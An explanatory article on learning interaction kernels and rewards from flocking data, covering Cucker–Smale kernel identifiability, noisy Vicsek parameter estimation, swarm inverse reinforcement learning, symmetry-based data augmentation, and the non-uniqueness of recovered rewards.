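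Other successes in the same test are weaker evidence. The estimated model flocked when the original did, but a model with a constant weight would have flocked too. The estimated model also reproduced the group's average velocity almost exactly, which surprised Maggioni and colleagues. But any weight that depends only on distance leaves the average velocity unchanged, so even a badly wrong estimate would have reproduced it.

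The method extends the one in *Nonparametric inference of interaction laws in systems of agents from trajectory data* (2018), which could also identify whether alignment or forces such as attraction drive a group. In *Learning Theory for Inferring Interaction Kernels in Second-Order Interacting Agent Systems* (2020), Miller, Tang and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true weight as the number of runs grows, at a rate that does not depend on the number of agents. Their proof requires a coercivity condition, which roughly means that different weights must produce measurably different accelerations in the data.

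### Distances that never occur

A pair of agents provides information about ψ(r) only while they are a distance r apart. If no two agents are ever more than 30 units apart, a weight that drops to zero beyond 30 fits the data as well as the true one.

Whether agents flock from every starting state depends on the weight at large distances. With β = 0.25 they always do, but with the cut-off version a hard enough push would split the group permanently. Recordings of a compact flock therefore cannot show whether it would stay together after such a push, unless one assumes a formula for the weight. Detecting a cut-off requires data on pairs of agents closer together than the cut-off distance and pairs farther apart. *A Sparse Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Estimation of Interaction Kernels* (2025) includes a Cucker–Smale test with a weight of this kind.

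Rare distances are a less severe problem. Maggioni and colleagues report that their estimate was accurate even at distances with few samples, probably because the true weight is smooth and the simulated positions contained no measurement errors. The 0.47% figure is not good evidence of accuracy at rare distances, because it gives them little weight.

*Learning Interaction Kernels from Collective Steady States* (Hao, Maggioni and Zhong, 2026) studies an extreme case, in which agents attract and repel each other until they come to rest. When 40 agents settle evenly around a ring, only 20 different distances occur. The method recovered the shape of the interaction exactly at those distances but could only interpolate between them. In another model, agents settled into a crystal, and the estimate was worst at short range because the agents never came that close.

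### Why an aligned flock reveals so little

If all agents have the same velocity, every difference v_j − v_i is zero, and the Cucker–Smale equation becomes

dv_i/dt = (K/N) Σ_j ψ(|x_j − x_i|) · 0 = 0

All agents fly straight whatever the alignment weight function ψ is, so no amount of data from this flock can distinguish one ψ from another. Hao and colleagues point out that different choices of ψ remain indistinguishable if the agents also attract and repel each other, unless ψ is related to those forces in a known way.

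ψ is also hard to recover from a nearly aligned flock. In the example with two agents, the observer calculates ψ as twice the acceleration divided by the velocity difference. If the measured acceleration is off by 0.01, the error in ψ is 0.01 when the velocities differ by 2, but when they differ by 0.02 it is 1, which is as large as the whole range of ψ.

Most of the information comes from the time before the agents' velocities converge. With K = 1 and a constant weight of 1, velocity differences fall by more than 99% within 5 time units, so many short recordings from different starting states are more useful than one long one.

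With noise, an observer can still learn about the alignment rule from a flock that has already aligned. In a continuous-time Vicsek model, random turns keep pushing agents off course, and the speed at which they return reveals how strongly they align. Suppose all agents influence each other equally and turn towards the average heading at a rate k times their deviation from it. If an observer measures the headings of N agents exactly for a time T, the typical error in k is about √(2k/(NT)). For k = 2, 100 agents and 100 time units, that is 0.02, or 1%. The error does not depend on the strength of the noise, because weaker noise causes smaller deviations but also disturbs the return less.

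Kurita and Kori (*Diagnosing parameter unidentifiability in stochastic dynamics with an application to flocking models*, 2026) tested whether longer observation helps recover the parameters of ten noisy flocking models. They simulated each model with known parameters and measured how sharply the fit worsens when the parameters change in the direction the data constrain least. For six models, including those with alignment only, this sharpness grew in proportion to the observation time. For the other four it did not, so longer recordings would not determine all the parameters.

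Two of those four models include an attraction whose strength depends on distance r through k tanh(m(r − d)), where d is a preferred distance and k and m are constants. Kurita and Kori found that the parameters become indistinguishable as the group approaches its ordered state. This is probably because the expression nearly equals km(r − d) when r is close to d, so only the product km can be estimated from the data.

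### Recovering a reward

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, Adrian Šošić and colleagues recovered a reward from 200 simulated Vicsek agents. The agents moved in a periodic square of side 1 with an interaction radius of 0.1, so each had about six neighbours on average. Their random turns had a standard deviation of 10°.

The method starts with a guess at the reward and trains a policy on it. It then changes the reward so that the observed behaviour outscores every policy trained so far by as wide a margin as possible, and repeats the process.

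With many agents, this could require a separate reward and policy for each. Šošić and colleagues avoided this by assuming that all agents have the same abilities and share one policy. They proved that any two agents with the same observation then receive the same future rewards on average, as long as swapping agents does not change the probability of a starting state. The problem thus reduces to that of a single agent, and the records of all 200 agents help to estimate its reward.

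The reward could depend only on an agent's misalignment, the angle between its heading and the average heading of its neighbours. This angle fell into one of 36 bins of 10°, so the reward was a list of 36 numbers. The policy chose among 13 turning angles of up to 60° to either side.

At first, half the agents made random turns while the others followed the best policy found so far. The share making random turns then shrank to zero. Mixing the two groups produced situations that would otherwise be rare, such as a few stray agents in an aligned crowd.

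Averaged over 100 experiments, the recovered reward was high for aligned agents and lower for misaligned ones. Agents trained on it came close to the original flock's polar order, and their order built up in a similar way. They did clearly better than agents trained on a reward estimated from a single agent's record.

They also outperformed agents trained on a hand-made reward, which was positive only in the bin around perfect alignment. Both rewards favour alignment, so the hand-made one was probably harder to learn from. An agent that reduces its misalignment from 90° to 30° gains nothing immediately under the hand-made reward.

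Researchers have since extended reward recovery to infinitely many agents, for example in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026). This approach is still limited by the assumption that all agents are alike. In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that demonstrations often come from agents with different, unknown objectives, and propose a method that infers this hidden context. In a flock of 100 with one stubborn agent, a shared policy would describe 99 agents well but not the stubborn one, which determines where the whole flock goes.

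### Learning from rotated and reflected flocks

Demonstrations are expensive to collect with real robots, so Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reduce the number needed. They used the fact that a flock's rule of movement stays the same when the whole scene is rotated or reflected. Rotations by multiples of 90° and reflections turn each demonstration into eight versions. Positions and directional actions change with the scene, but distances do not.

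Tian and colleagues added this to two existing methods, MA-AIRL and MA-GAIL. In both, a neural network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish demonstrations from the behaviour of the agents in training. The agents receive a higher reward when the discriminator rates their behaviour as more like a demonstration. The discriminator also trains on rotated and reflected versions of the agents' own behaviour, since it could otherwise learn to recognise the transformations instead of the demonstrators.

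The Vicsek task had ten agents and between 100 and 700 demonstrations, and its score was based on polar order. With 300 demonstrations, the transformed copies raised MA-AIRL's score from 247.5 to 286.2 and MA-GAIL's from 271.3 to 285.5. With 100 demonstrations, MA-AIRL with copies scored 266.1, more than with 300 demonstrations and no copies. MA-AIRL with copies still did worse in larger groups, scoring 255.4 with 20 agents and 300 demonstrations.

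Rotated copies can also rule out some false explanations. If most of the demonstrated flocks happen to fly east, a reward for flying east fits them nearly as well as a reward for alignment, but it no longer does once the data also include flocks flying north, west and south. Agents that observe only relative angles, like those of Šošić and colleagues, don't need rotated copies because rotating the flock doesn't change what they observe. Rotated copies would be wrong if there is wind or a real destination.

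### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Tian and colleagues also give a formula for all the rewards that make an observed joint policy optimal:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ · (average of V(s′)) − c(s, a)

Here s is the state of the group, a is the agents' joint action, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor. V can be any function of the state. The penalty c is zero for actions that the observed agents take, and zero or positive for all others.

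If V and c are both zero, the reward is always zero, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. If V is zero and c is 1, the reward penalises every departure from the observed behaviour, so it only restates the rule.

The terms with V are potential-based additions of the kind Ng and colleagues studied. They do not affect which policy is best, but they can make a reward very misleading. Let γ = 0.9 and V = −Φ, where Φ is polar order, and let c be positive for any departure from Vicsek's rule. While agents follow the rule, a perfectly aligned flock receives −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 at every step, and a disordered one receives about 0. Vicsek's rule is still optimal, because the step from disorder to perfect order earns 0.9, which exactly offsets the later losses after discounting. Someone who looked only at the rewards for aligned and disordered flocks would wrongly conclude that the agents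 should avoid alignment.

This ambiguity also arises outside flocks, and *DIML* (2026) describes it as a central theme of research on inferring the rewards of several agents. When the data do not determine a single reward, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) constructs a set of feasible rewards.

Researchers can also narrow the choice by restricting what the reward may depend on, but the restriction affects which reward they recover. Šošić and colleagues' reward could depend only on misalignment, so their method could not have found any other goal. If they had applied it to the agents of Durve and colleagues, which learned Vicsek's rule from a penalty for losing neighbours, it would probably have returned a reward for alignment. Agents trained on that reward would have imitated the originals well, even though the recovered objective was wrong. Good imitation is therefore not evidence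 that a method has found the true objective.

The two objectives would lead to different behaviour if agents could also see their neighbours' positions and were retrained. Agents penalised for losing neighbours should then learn to turn towards the group when they fall behind. Agents rewarded only for alignment would have no reason to turn and would keep flying parallel to the others.
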